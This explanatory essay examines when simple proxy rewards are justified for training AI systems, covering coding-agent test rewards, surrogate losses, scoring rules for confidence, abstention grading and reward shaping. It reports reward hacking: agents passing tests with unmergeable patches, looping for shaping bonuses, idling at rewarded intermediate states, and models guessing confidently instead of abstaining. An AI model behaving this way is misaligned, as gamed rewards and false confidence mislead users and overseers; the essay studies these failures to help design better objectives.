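# Simple Proxy Objectives for Training AI Systems: When Are They Justified?

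## What a proxy objective is and what would justify one

A proxy objective is the reward, loss or score that designers use to train an AI system in place of their actual goal for it. They use one because training requires a number for every attempt the system makes, and the actual goal is usually hard to write down and harder to measure. Whether a proxy is good enough depends on how it relates to that goal, and people who defend simple proxies often have quite different relations in mind.

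### A coding agent and its tests

Take a coding agent: a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Somebody gives it a bug report from a software project. The agent looks through the code, makes changes and submits a patch, which is the set of edits it proposes. The trainers then run a suite of tests that the agent has not seen, each a small program that checks one piece of behaviour. If the patch passes every test, the reward is 1. If it fails even one, the reward is 0. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this the standard recipe for training such agents and write it as a product:

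R(s) = o₁(s) × o₂(s) × … × oₘ(s)

Here s is the state of the code after the patch, m is the number of tests, and each o is 1 if its test passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the product zero. Some systems learn only from this kind of reward. For example, the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists DeepSWE, a coding agent whose only reward was verified completion of the task.

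People who use software want more than code that passes its tests. They want it to behave correctly on inputs that nobody thought to test, and they want the next programmer to be able to read and change it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how often code passes its tests but falls short of what a project needs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests attached. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the same projects had already adopted, so METR scaled the results to that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly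 half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the code, and failure to fix the bug at all.

That measures the gap between tests and users on one benchmark, with agents no newer than September 2025. The agents had one try and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting would probably remove many of the faults. The study also doesn't show that training on tests caused the faults, because it used the tests only to grade finished agents. But it does show that passing the tests is far from the same as satisfying the maintainer.

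### What training does with the reward

An objective is the quantity a training process pushes up (a reward) or down (a loss). The choice between them makes little difference, and Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, follows a standard textbook in treating the loss as a utility function with its sign reversed. A score is any number that grades an output, whether or not a system trains on it.

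Even simple cases involve a proxy. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a system that labels images. Its designers want it to label new pictures correctly. Training raises the probability that it gives the right label to pictures in a fixed collection, and the loss measures how far off it is on each one. The designers hope that success on the collection carries over to new pictures.

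The coding agent learns by reinforcement. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do next, is a neural network. The policy works with probabilities, so the agent will do different things on different attempts at the same bug. Training has the agent make several attempts, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the network to make what the agent did in the better attempts more probable. Xu and colleagues judge "better" by comparing each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and two pass. A passing attempt has a reward of 1 and the other seven average 1/7, so it gets a credit of 6/7. A failing attempt has a reward of 0 and the other seven average 2/7, so it gets −2/7. A passing patch gets the same 6/7 whether its code is clean or unreadable.

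Training starts from a base policy, and it is useful to know how far it has moved from there. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token v in its vocabulary. If p is the trained policy and q the base policy, the divergence at that step is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) [log p(v) − log q(v)]

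with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies the formula in this way, token by token, to compare a trained policy with its base. For a small example, let there be only two tokens. The base policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Had the two policies agreed, it would have been zero. It is also not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q gives 0.51.

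Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which moves away from the base policy without any retraining. The divergence from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to express how strongly they had optimized a proxy. A thousand samples give a divergence of about 6 nats and sixty thousand give about 10, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

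KL divergence also serves as a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) writes the penalised objective as the expected reward minus β × KL(π‖a), where π is the policy in training, a is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Moving further from the base policy improves this objective only if the expected reward rises by more than the penalty does. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes this penalty as the most common defence against a policy that finds shortcuts in its reward. However, Dymetman cites recent work that drops it as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning.

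KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, not whether the movement is harmful. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, and they warn against using it to compare the two methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the proxy or the true objective. A small, targeted adjustment can also change the policy's behaviour drastically while barely increasing the divergence.

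### Three kinds of proxy

Proxies differ in how they simplify. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper about when maximising a stand-in does harm, distinguishes three ways.

A subset proxy counts only some of the features that matter. In Neth's notation, the true utility depends on n features of the world and the proxy depends on only k of them. His everyday example is step count as a proxy for health, which depends on many things besides walking. The coding agent's reward is also a subset proxy, because it measures behaviour under test but not readability, and it covers security and speed only if somebody has written tests for them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, finds that existing rewards for software typically cover only part of what programmers care about.

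Another sort of proxy keeps all the features but simplifies the formula that combines them. If the true value is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, one can guess that they are equal and use x + y. A coding reward equal to the share of tests passed does this, because it weights every test equally. But as Xu and colleagues point out, one function of a program may have a single difficult test while another has a hundred trivial ones, and the second function then gets a hundred times the weight of the first.

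A correlated proxy measures something other than the true objective that tends to go along with it. For example, SWE-RL, a coding system in the survey by Masud and colleagues, rewards the textual similarity between the agent's patch and a reference patch, without running the tests. Users don't want similarity for its own sake, and the reward works to the extent that patches similar to the reference tend to be correct.

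A single reward can belong to more than one of these kinds. Passing the tests is a subset proxy because it leaves out readability, and it is also only a correlate of correct behaviour on inputs the tests never try. The classification is still useful because each kind needs a different remedy. A missing feature can be fixed by adding a term to the reward, and bad weights by adjusting them. For a correlate, the designer has to check whether the correlation survives training, because the agent will produce patches unlike the ones people first inferred it from.

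Economists call that last worry Goodhart's law, the adage that once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law goes back to a 1975 article by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy.

### Four senses of "simple"

A "simple" objective can be one that depends on few features, has a short description, takes few resources to evaluate, or is easy to optimise. People switch between these meanings, but an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

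A reward model is a neural network trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. It takes a request and a response and returns a number, which is much cheaper than asking a person. Human labels were so expensive that Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of humans in their experiments. But a reward model has no short description. The only complete statement of what it rewards is the list of its parameters, and theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion. Nobody knows how many features such a model responds to.

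By contrast, the all-or-nothing test reward has a simple rule but can be very hard to learn from. The rule fits on one line, although the tests themselves may run to thousands, and it depends only on the test outcomes. If all eight attempts at a bug fail, every attempt scores 0 against an average of 0, so all the credits are zero and the agent learns nothing from that bug. An attempt that was one line away from a fix gets the same score as one that deleted the project. This reward can also take a lot of resources to compute. Masud and colleagues classify tests as a check that takes few resources when the task is to write a short program, but many when the agent works on a whole repository, which is why some researchers use similarity scores there instead.

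Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed keeps the description short and the features the same, and nearly every attempt then yields some information, but it can score an agent that does nothing above one that fixes the bug. Most tests in a real project check that existing functions still work, so they pass before the agent has done anything. If 95 tests out of 100 are like that and the other 5 check the fix, an agent that submits an empty patch scores 0.95, while one that fixes the bug completely but breaks six old tests scores 0.94. Xu and colleagues argue that this discourages agents from making changes, and when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the raw share of tests passed, its performance collapsed early in training. Training the same model with the all-or-nothing reward raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved in a single attempt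 from 26.0% to 34.6%. With a more elaborate reward, which groups tests that behave alike and gives more weight to those that few attempts pass, it reached 38.3%. The reward with the longer description was therefore easier to optimise and produced better results. The benchmark counts a problem as solved when the tests pass, so these figures don't measure what a maintainer would think of the patches.

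None of the four senses concerns the trained system, so an argument for simple models is not by itself an argument for simple objectives. A simple objective can produce a very complicated model. For example, Boge discusses AlphaFold2, a complex, opaque model specialised to predicting the shapes of proteins. The main component of its loss is roughly the average distance between each atom's predicted and actual positions. An objective can also be larger than the model it trains. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the largest proxy reward model had 3 billion.

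### Four standards of justification

People have proposed at least four standards for justifying a proxy, each requiring less agreement between the proxy and the true objective than the one before.

1. Same ranking: the proxy ranks all policies as the true objective does.
2. Same optimum: the policy that is best by the proxy is also best by the true objective.
3. Improvement: pursuing the proxy leaves things better, by the true objective, than they are now.
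4. Worth the cost: the proxy beats the available alternatives once one counts what a better objective would cost.

To be sure of ranking every policy correctly, as the same-ranking standard requires, a proxy must match the true objective on the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as on their order. It can use a different unit and zero point. The sizes matter because a policy can produce a range of outcomes, and its value is their average. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy puts them in the right order but scores them 0, 9 and 10. One policy always produces the middle outcome, while another produces the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time. The second policy is better by the true objective, averaging 5 against 1, but worse by the proxy, averaging 5 against 9.

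Neth observes that a change to a utility function can preserve which state is best while scrambling the order of all the others. Similarly, a proxy can have the same best policy as the true objective and rank the rest in any order, so agreement at the optimum is reassuring only if training gets to the optimum or near it. Several policies can also tie for best by the proxy. The ideal coding agent presumably passes every test, but so can a policy that writes working but unreadable code. Dymetman shows that a pass/fail reward gives its maximum to every policy whose outputs all pass, from one that always repeats a single accepted answer to one that keeps all the variety of the base policy. The standard therefore has to require that every policy that is best by the proxy is also best by the true objective.

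Improvement is a weaker requirement, under which the trained policy only has to be better than the base policy. Whether a proxy meets it can depend on the base policy and on how long training runs. An agent that already writes clean, working code has more to lose from being trained to pass tests than one whose patches mostly crash. Neth gives conditions under which optimizing a subset proxy for long enough must leave the policy worse than when it started. The observational evidence for coding agents is mixed. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from the AI company Anthropic, METR saw a large rise in pass rates, but also more patches that passed the tests and still failed at their core function. The two models will have differed in much besides any training on tests, so this comparison can't settle whether such training is an improvement.

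Cost is one standard for justifying a proxy because finding out what one truly wants and measuring it takes money and time. As Neth notes, this is worth doing only if it costs less than what would be lost by using the proxy. METR paid four maintainers an hourly wage to review 296 patches. Qwen3-Coder, a coding model discussed in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, was trained by running code in 20,000 environments in parallel, and maintainers could not review code at that rate. Usually, though, the alternative to a simple proxy is a somewhat better proxy. Masud and colleagues describe one system that adds a learned judgement of the model's reasoning, but only for code that has already passed its tests, so that good reasoning can't compensate for code that doesn't work.

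This last standard requires the least of the proxy, since a proxy can meet it merely because every alternative is worse. But it is weaker than requiring improvement only when keeping the base policy is impossible or has drawbacks of its own. If keeping the base policy is an option and has no drawbacks, a proxy that beats every alternative also improves on the present situation.

The all-or-nothing test reward fails both the same-ranking and the same-optimum standards because it gives equal scores to policies that a maintainer could easily tell apart. Its defenders have to argue that training on it improves the base policy or that no better reward is practical. Either argument needs evidence about patch quality that does not come from the tests.

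## Simple losses and scores that provably agree with the harder goal

Mathematical proofs show that some simple proxies, unlike the coding agent's test reward, meet the same-ranking or same-optimum standard, or come close enough that one can calculate the shortfall. The best known are smooth losses that replace a count of errors, scores for probability forecasts, and bonuses for partial progress towards a goal.

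### Replacing the error count with a smooth loss

Suppose a classifier has to sort pictures into cats and everything else with as few mistakes as possible. It computes a number f(x) for each picture x and answers "cat" if the number is positive. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for anything else. The product m = y × f(x), known as the margin, is then positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The goal can be stated exactly as a count of mistakes, but that count is hard to minimise. A small adjustment to the classifier usually changes no answers, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments would help. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that minimising the count directly is computationally intractable for many classes of classifier.

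The usual way round this is a surrogate loss, an easily minimised loss that takes the place of one that is hard to minimise. Three common ones are:

- hinge: max(0, 1 − m)
- squared: (1 − m)²
- logistic: log(1 + e^(−m))

A picture with a margin of −1 has a hinge loss of 2, a squared loss of 4 and a logistic loss of about 1.31. All three losses fall steadily as the margin rises from −1 towards 1, so even a tiny improvement in f(x) lowers them. They are also convex, so they have no dips in which a search could get stuck. If f depends linearly on the trained parameters, the total loss is convex in those parameters too, and standard methods can find its lowest value efficiently. Raising the probability of the correct label, as LaCroix's image labeller does, amounts to lowering the logistic loss or its counterpart for many labels.

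Nobody wants a low hinge loss for its own sake, though, so it matters how much a low surrogate loss implies about errors. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for any classifier f and any distribution of pictures and labels,

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*

Here R(f) is the classifier's error rate and R* is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve, which is above zero if the labels are noisy. The difference between them is the excess error. The right-hand side is the corresponding excess for the surrogate loss φ. The function ψ depends only on the choice of surrogate, and it determines how much excess error a given excess loss allows. Suppose the excess loss is 0.01. For the squared loss, ψ(θ) = θ², so the excess error is at most √0.01, or 0.1. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = |θ|, so it is at most 0.01. For the exponential loss e^(−m), which the learning algorithm AdaBoost uses, ψ(θ) = 1 −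 √(1 − θ²), so it is at most about 0.14.

These bounds are as tight as they can be. For example, if a picture is so blurred that only 55% of pictures like it show a cat, the best value of f under the squared loss is 0.1, with an expected loss of 0.99. A classifier that outputs 0 has an expected loss of 1, so its excess loss is 0.01. But an output of 0 counts as "not a cat", which is wrong 55% of the time, while "cat" would be wrong only 45% of the time. The excess error is therefore exactly 0.1.

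The hinge loss is not necessarily ten times better, because the losses have different scales and 0.01 may be harder to reach on one than on the other. The hinge loss also discards information. Its best output is +1 or −1, depending on which label is more likely, whereas the best output under the squared loss is 2η − 1, where η is the probability that the label is +1. If a picture has a 0.7 chance of showing a cat, the squared loss's best output is 0.4, from which one can recover the 0.7. This gives designers who want to know how sure the classifier is a reason to prefer the squared loss despite its weaker bound.

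The bound is informative only if, for every picture whose two labels are not equally likely, restricting f to the wrong sign makes the best achievable surrogate loss strictly worse. Bartlett and colleagues call such a loss classification-calibrated and show that a convex loss qualifies exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0. The condition is easy to violate by accident. One of their examples is a loss equal to e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones. It is convex and decreasing and looks much like AdaBoost's loss, but it has a kink at zero. For any picture with a chance between one third and two thirds of showing a cat, the output that minimises this loss is exactly 0. A classifier trained perfectly on it would therefore treat a picture that is 60% likely to show a cat the same as one that is 40% likely.

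### When the classifier cannot be just anything

The bound compares the classifier with the best of all possible functions. Real training chooses from a limited class, and the function in that class with the lowest surrogate loss can have a very poor error rate. Suppose there are four equally common examples, three at x = 1 with the label +1 and one at x = 10 with the label −1, and the only available functions are f(x) = wx for some number w. Any positive w misclassifies only the example at x = 10, while any negative w misclassifies the other three. The total hinge loss, 3 × max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 10w), is lowest at w = −0.1, where it equals 3.3, so minimising it selects a classifier that makes three errors instead of one. Minimising the squared or logistic loss also gives a negative w, because the distant example dominates the total.

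This doesn't contradict the theorem. A function free to take any value at each point could reach zero hinge loss, so the chosen classifier has an average excess loss of 0.825, and its excess error of 0.75 is below that bound. But the theorem is no longer useful here, because it measures excess loss from zero and no classifier in the class comes close to zero loss.

The problem also occurs beyond contrived data with an outlier. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed in 2013 that a loss that fails the unrestricted test (calibration, extended to several labels) can do better than one that passes it. They built problems with several labels that some linear classifier solves perfectly. For linear classifiers on these problems, the loss that passes the test left the error rate above a fixed positive level, while the loss that fails it brought the error rate down to zero.

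Learning theorists have since proved H-consistency bounds, where H is the class of functions a learner may use. These compare the trained classifier with the best member of H on both errors and surrogate loss. The bounds include a correction term, which measures how much better H could do if a different member could handle each input. Here, using a separate w for each of the four examples would reduce the hinge loss to zero, so the correction is the full 0.825 and the bound does not rule out the bad result.

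A large neural network is flexible enough to come near the unrestricted case, so the correction is small. But its loss is not convex in its parameters, so the argument that training will find the minimum no longer applies. Bartlett and colleagues wrote when convex methods had largely displaced neural networks in machine learning. Researchers have since returned to neural networks, and they still use surrogate losses and the theorem that connects them to errors, but without the guarantee that training will minimize those losses.

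Even when all its conditions hold, the guarantee concerns the optimum, and lowering the surrogate loss doesn't always reduce errors. A calibrated surrogate with an unrestricted class therefore meets the same-optimum standard but not the same-ranking standard. It also comes with a bound on how far the error rate can be above its minimum when the surrogate loss is slightly above its own.

### Scores for honest forecasts

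Designers often want a system to report how likely something is, not just which answer is more likely. A score for such reports is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their actual belief.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports a probability q. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, charges (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected charge is

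0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. For a belief p and a report q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if q = p.

A linear score uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, so the penalty for reporting a probability q of rain is 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't. This score is slightly simpler, but it rewards exaggeration. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises. It is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1. A forecaster trained on this score would learn to report 1 whenever rain was more likely than not, and 0 otherwise.

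Forecasters who know more also get better Brier scores. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who reports 0.5 every day is honest and has an average loss of 0.25. One who can tell the days with a 90% chance of rain from those with a 10% chance, and reports those probabilities, has an average loss of only 0.09.

Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Language models train on this score during pretraining, their first stage, when they learn to predict the next token of a large body of text. The score works as the theory says, but the models still produce falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses the reason. The score is best when the model's probabilities match those of the text, and the paper argues that a model fitted in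 this way tends to be well calibrated, meaning roughly that things it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. But some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. The paper concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

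A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no such errors, but it would predict the text very badly. The logarithmic score agrees with the goal of matching the distribution of text, which is different from the goal of giving true answers, which is what people want from a finished assistant.

### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

Later stages of training are supposed to close this gap. Many of them reward the model for matching a known answer, giving 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, and most benchmarks grade the same way. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, because "I don't know" always scores 0, while any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. When the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3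 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". On such benchmarks, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that better models won't make the issue go away, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the argument by the same authors.

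They prove that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from it. That is an empirical question, and a survey of benchmarks can't answer it.

The repair takes one line of algebra. Keep 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", but subtract a penalty k for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p expects p − k(1 − p) from answering, which is positive exactly when k < p/(1 − p). If the designers want an answer only above some confidence t, they should set

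k = t/(1 − t)

With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, with t = 0.75 it is 3, and with t = 0.9 it is 9. At t = 0.75, if a model is 80% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer. If it is 70% sure, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where every guess is worth making.

Giving t points for "I don't know", 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake creates the same incentives without negative marks. These scores come from multiplying those in the first scheme by 1 − t and then adding t, so the same response is best under both. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining during training considerably reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

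The algebra doesn't determine the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake would do, but that this harm differs between problems, applications and users. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adapt to any value and the exact choice matters less. This helps with benchmarks, but a designer who deploys a model for medical questions still has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

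### Adding a Brier term

The grader can avoid fixing a threshold in advance by having the model state a confidence q along with its answer, then drawing a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If q is at least t, the answer counts, and the reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If q is lower than t, the grader treats the response as "I don't know" and gives a reward of t. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is q + (1 − q²)/2 for a correct answer and (1 − q²)/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these amounts and subtracting 1, which again changes no incentives, gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the ordinary correctness reward minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this reward by the same averaging, and also shows that a distribution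 of thresholds concentrated near 0 and 1 leads to a version of the logarithmic score.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) derives the same reward from the theory of scoring rules and proves that it encourages both correct answers and honest confidence. This needs proof because a language model, unlike a weather forecaster, has some control over the outcome it is forecasting. Under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.7 has an expected reward of −0.21. The model could get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the correctness reward added, an answer with probability p of being correct and a stated confidence of p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The 0.7 answer now has an expected reward of 0.49, while the deliberately wrong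 answer still gets 0. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score here. With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt with a 0.5 chance of success has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer again scores higher. Damani and colleagues show that the result also holds for scoring rules with a bounded penalty, if the correctness reward has enough weight.

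They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one set of models on 20,000 examples based on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that some questions were impossible to answer with confidence. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, so a score of zero means perfect calibration.

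| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always claimed complete certainty would get the same figures as the correctness-only model, which was right on 63% of the HotpotQA questions (1 − 0.63 = 0.37). The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on this dataset but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. For models trained on mathematics problems, calibration error fell less, from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with the Brier term and 72.9% without it.

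The evidence on whether correctness rewards worsen calibration is more mixed than the theory might suggest. During correctness-only training, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose. It worsened only on datasets the model had not trained on. An error of 0.21 on those datasets is still large, and the trained model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

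As an alternative to changing the reward, Damani and colleagues kept the correctness-only model and trained a second model to predict when it was right. This reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07. On mathematics, it matched the new reward's 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It did less well on the six other datasets, with an error of 0.24, and it requires running two large models. A designer who can run both could defend the simple right/wrong reward for in-domain use. Otherwise, the new reward is better and adds only one term.

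### Bonuses for progress

A reward can match the goal exactly and still be very hard to learn from. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, uses the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position fully captures what a player wants. A program that starts with random moves would get one number for a whole game and no indication of which moves mattered. Players care about taking pieces only because it helps them win, but a designer might be tempted to add points for it.

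Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider to reach a destination, giving it a bonus whenever it got closer but no penalty for moving away. The agent learned to ride in small circles near the start, collecting the bonus on the half of each circle that led towards the destination.

The obvious repair is to charge for moving away as much as one pays for moving closer. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. Choose any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, add the bonus

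γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which training multiplies rewards for each step they lie in the future. The theorem says that the best policy with the bonus is the same as the best policy without it, whatever Φ is.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same total and their ranking cannot change. Potential-based shaping therefore meets the same-ranking standard.

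For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the destination in metres, and let γ be 0.99. Riding from 100 metres to 99 earns 0.99 × (−99) + 100 = 1.99, and riding back earns 0.99 × (−100) + 99 = 0, for a total of 1.99. Standing still at 100 metres earns 1 per step, which after discounting also comes to 1.99 over two steps, so riding in circles has no advantage over standing still.

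For the result to hold, the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. If training cuts an episode off while the agent is in a state with high potential, some of the bonus remains and can affect the ranking of policies. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any bonus on transitions that does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the best policies with the bonus are not the best without it. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another kind of bonus, but has to check that it keeps the best policies the same.

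The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bonus will speed up learning, and sometimes the bonus can't. All of the coding agent's attempts at a bug start from the same code. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus on the share of tests passed would therefore add the same total to each attempt and cancel out when the trainers compare them. The bonus helps only if the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

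### Rewarding means as if they were ends

The best potential is the value function, which gives the future reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts well from then on. With this potential, the agent can tell immediately from the bonus whether a step was good. But using the same values as the reward itself does great damage.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) demonstrates this in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

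Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, give it a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The policy that maximizes the proxy therefore never goes to the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing value into the reward to any fixed degree, however slight, has this result once M is large enough and ε small enough.

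The 5 would have been harmless as a potential, because the agent would gain it on entering the intermediate state, lose it on leaving, and get nothing for staying.

Designers who write rewards by hand can follow that rule, but it is harder to follow with a reward model, because people who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The standard method of fitting a reward model assumes that they judge only what happens within the clips. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps and choose according to where each one leads, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. Van Roy describes a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on people's comparisons of clips climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. One remedy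 he mentions is to fit a reward and a value function together, so that the value function can account for the future rewards people expect.

It is unclear how common the severe version is. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. They expect problems when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding but promising state is easy to stay in. Many tasks lack one of these features, and a bonus for means may do little harm in those tasks.

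### What the guarantees take for granted

All these results start from a goal that had already been stated formally. Bartlett and colleagues bound the number of disagreements with the labels, and their theorem would hold even if the labels were wrong. The Brier term trains a model to accurately report its chance of matching the answer key. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designers started with, including a bad one. The proofs justify only replacing one formal objective with another that is easier to compute, learn from or answer honestly.

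The coding agent's formal objective is to pass the tests. Its designers could add a Brier term and get a reliable estimate of the probability that a patch will pass, but that estimate would not measure whether a maintainer could read the patch.

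## When a limited learner does better with a reward other than the true one

Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but that is little help to an agent that could never have found the best policy in the first place. For such an agent, there is an argument for departing from the true reward (one that measures the true objective exactly) even when the designers can compute it:

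1. Every real learner has limited data, training time, memory or ability to plan ahead.
2. What it ends up doing depends on how those limits interact with its reward.
3. Designers judge the result by the true objective, whatever reward the learner had.
4. So the reward that leads to the best result may differ from the true reward.

The reward that works best for a limited learner may differ from the true one. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on the learner, so much of the evidence comes from building limited learners and testing different rewards on them.

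### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the designer's task as a search:

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all rewards r in a set R

Here h is the history that the agent produces when it learns from the reward r, and F is the designers' own score for that history. The maximising reward r* is the optimal reward. If R includes the true reward, r* by definition does at least as well as the true reward, but whether it does better is an open question.

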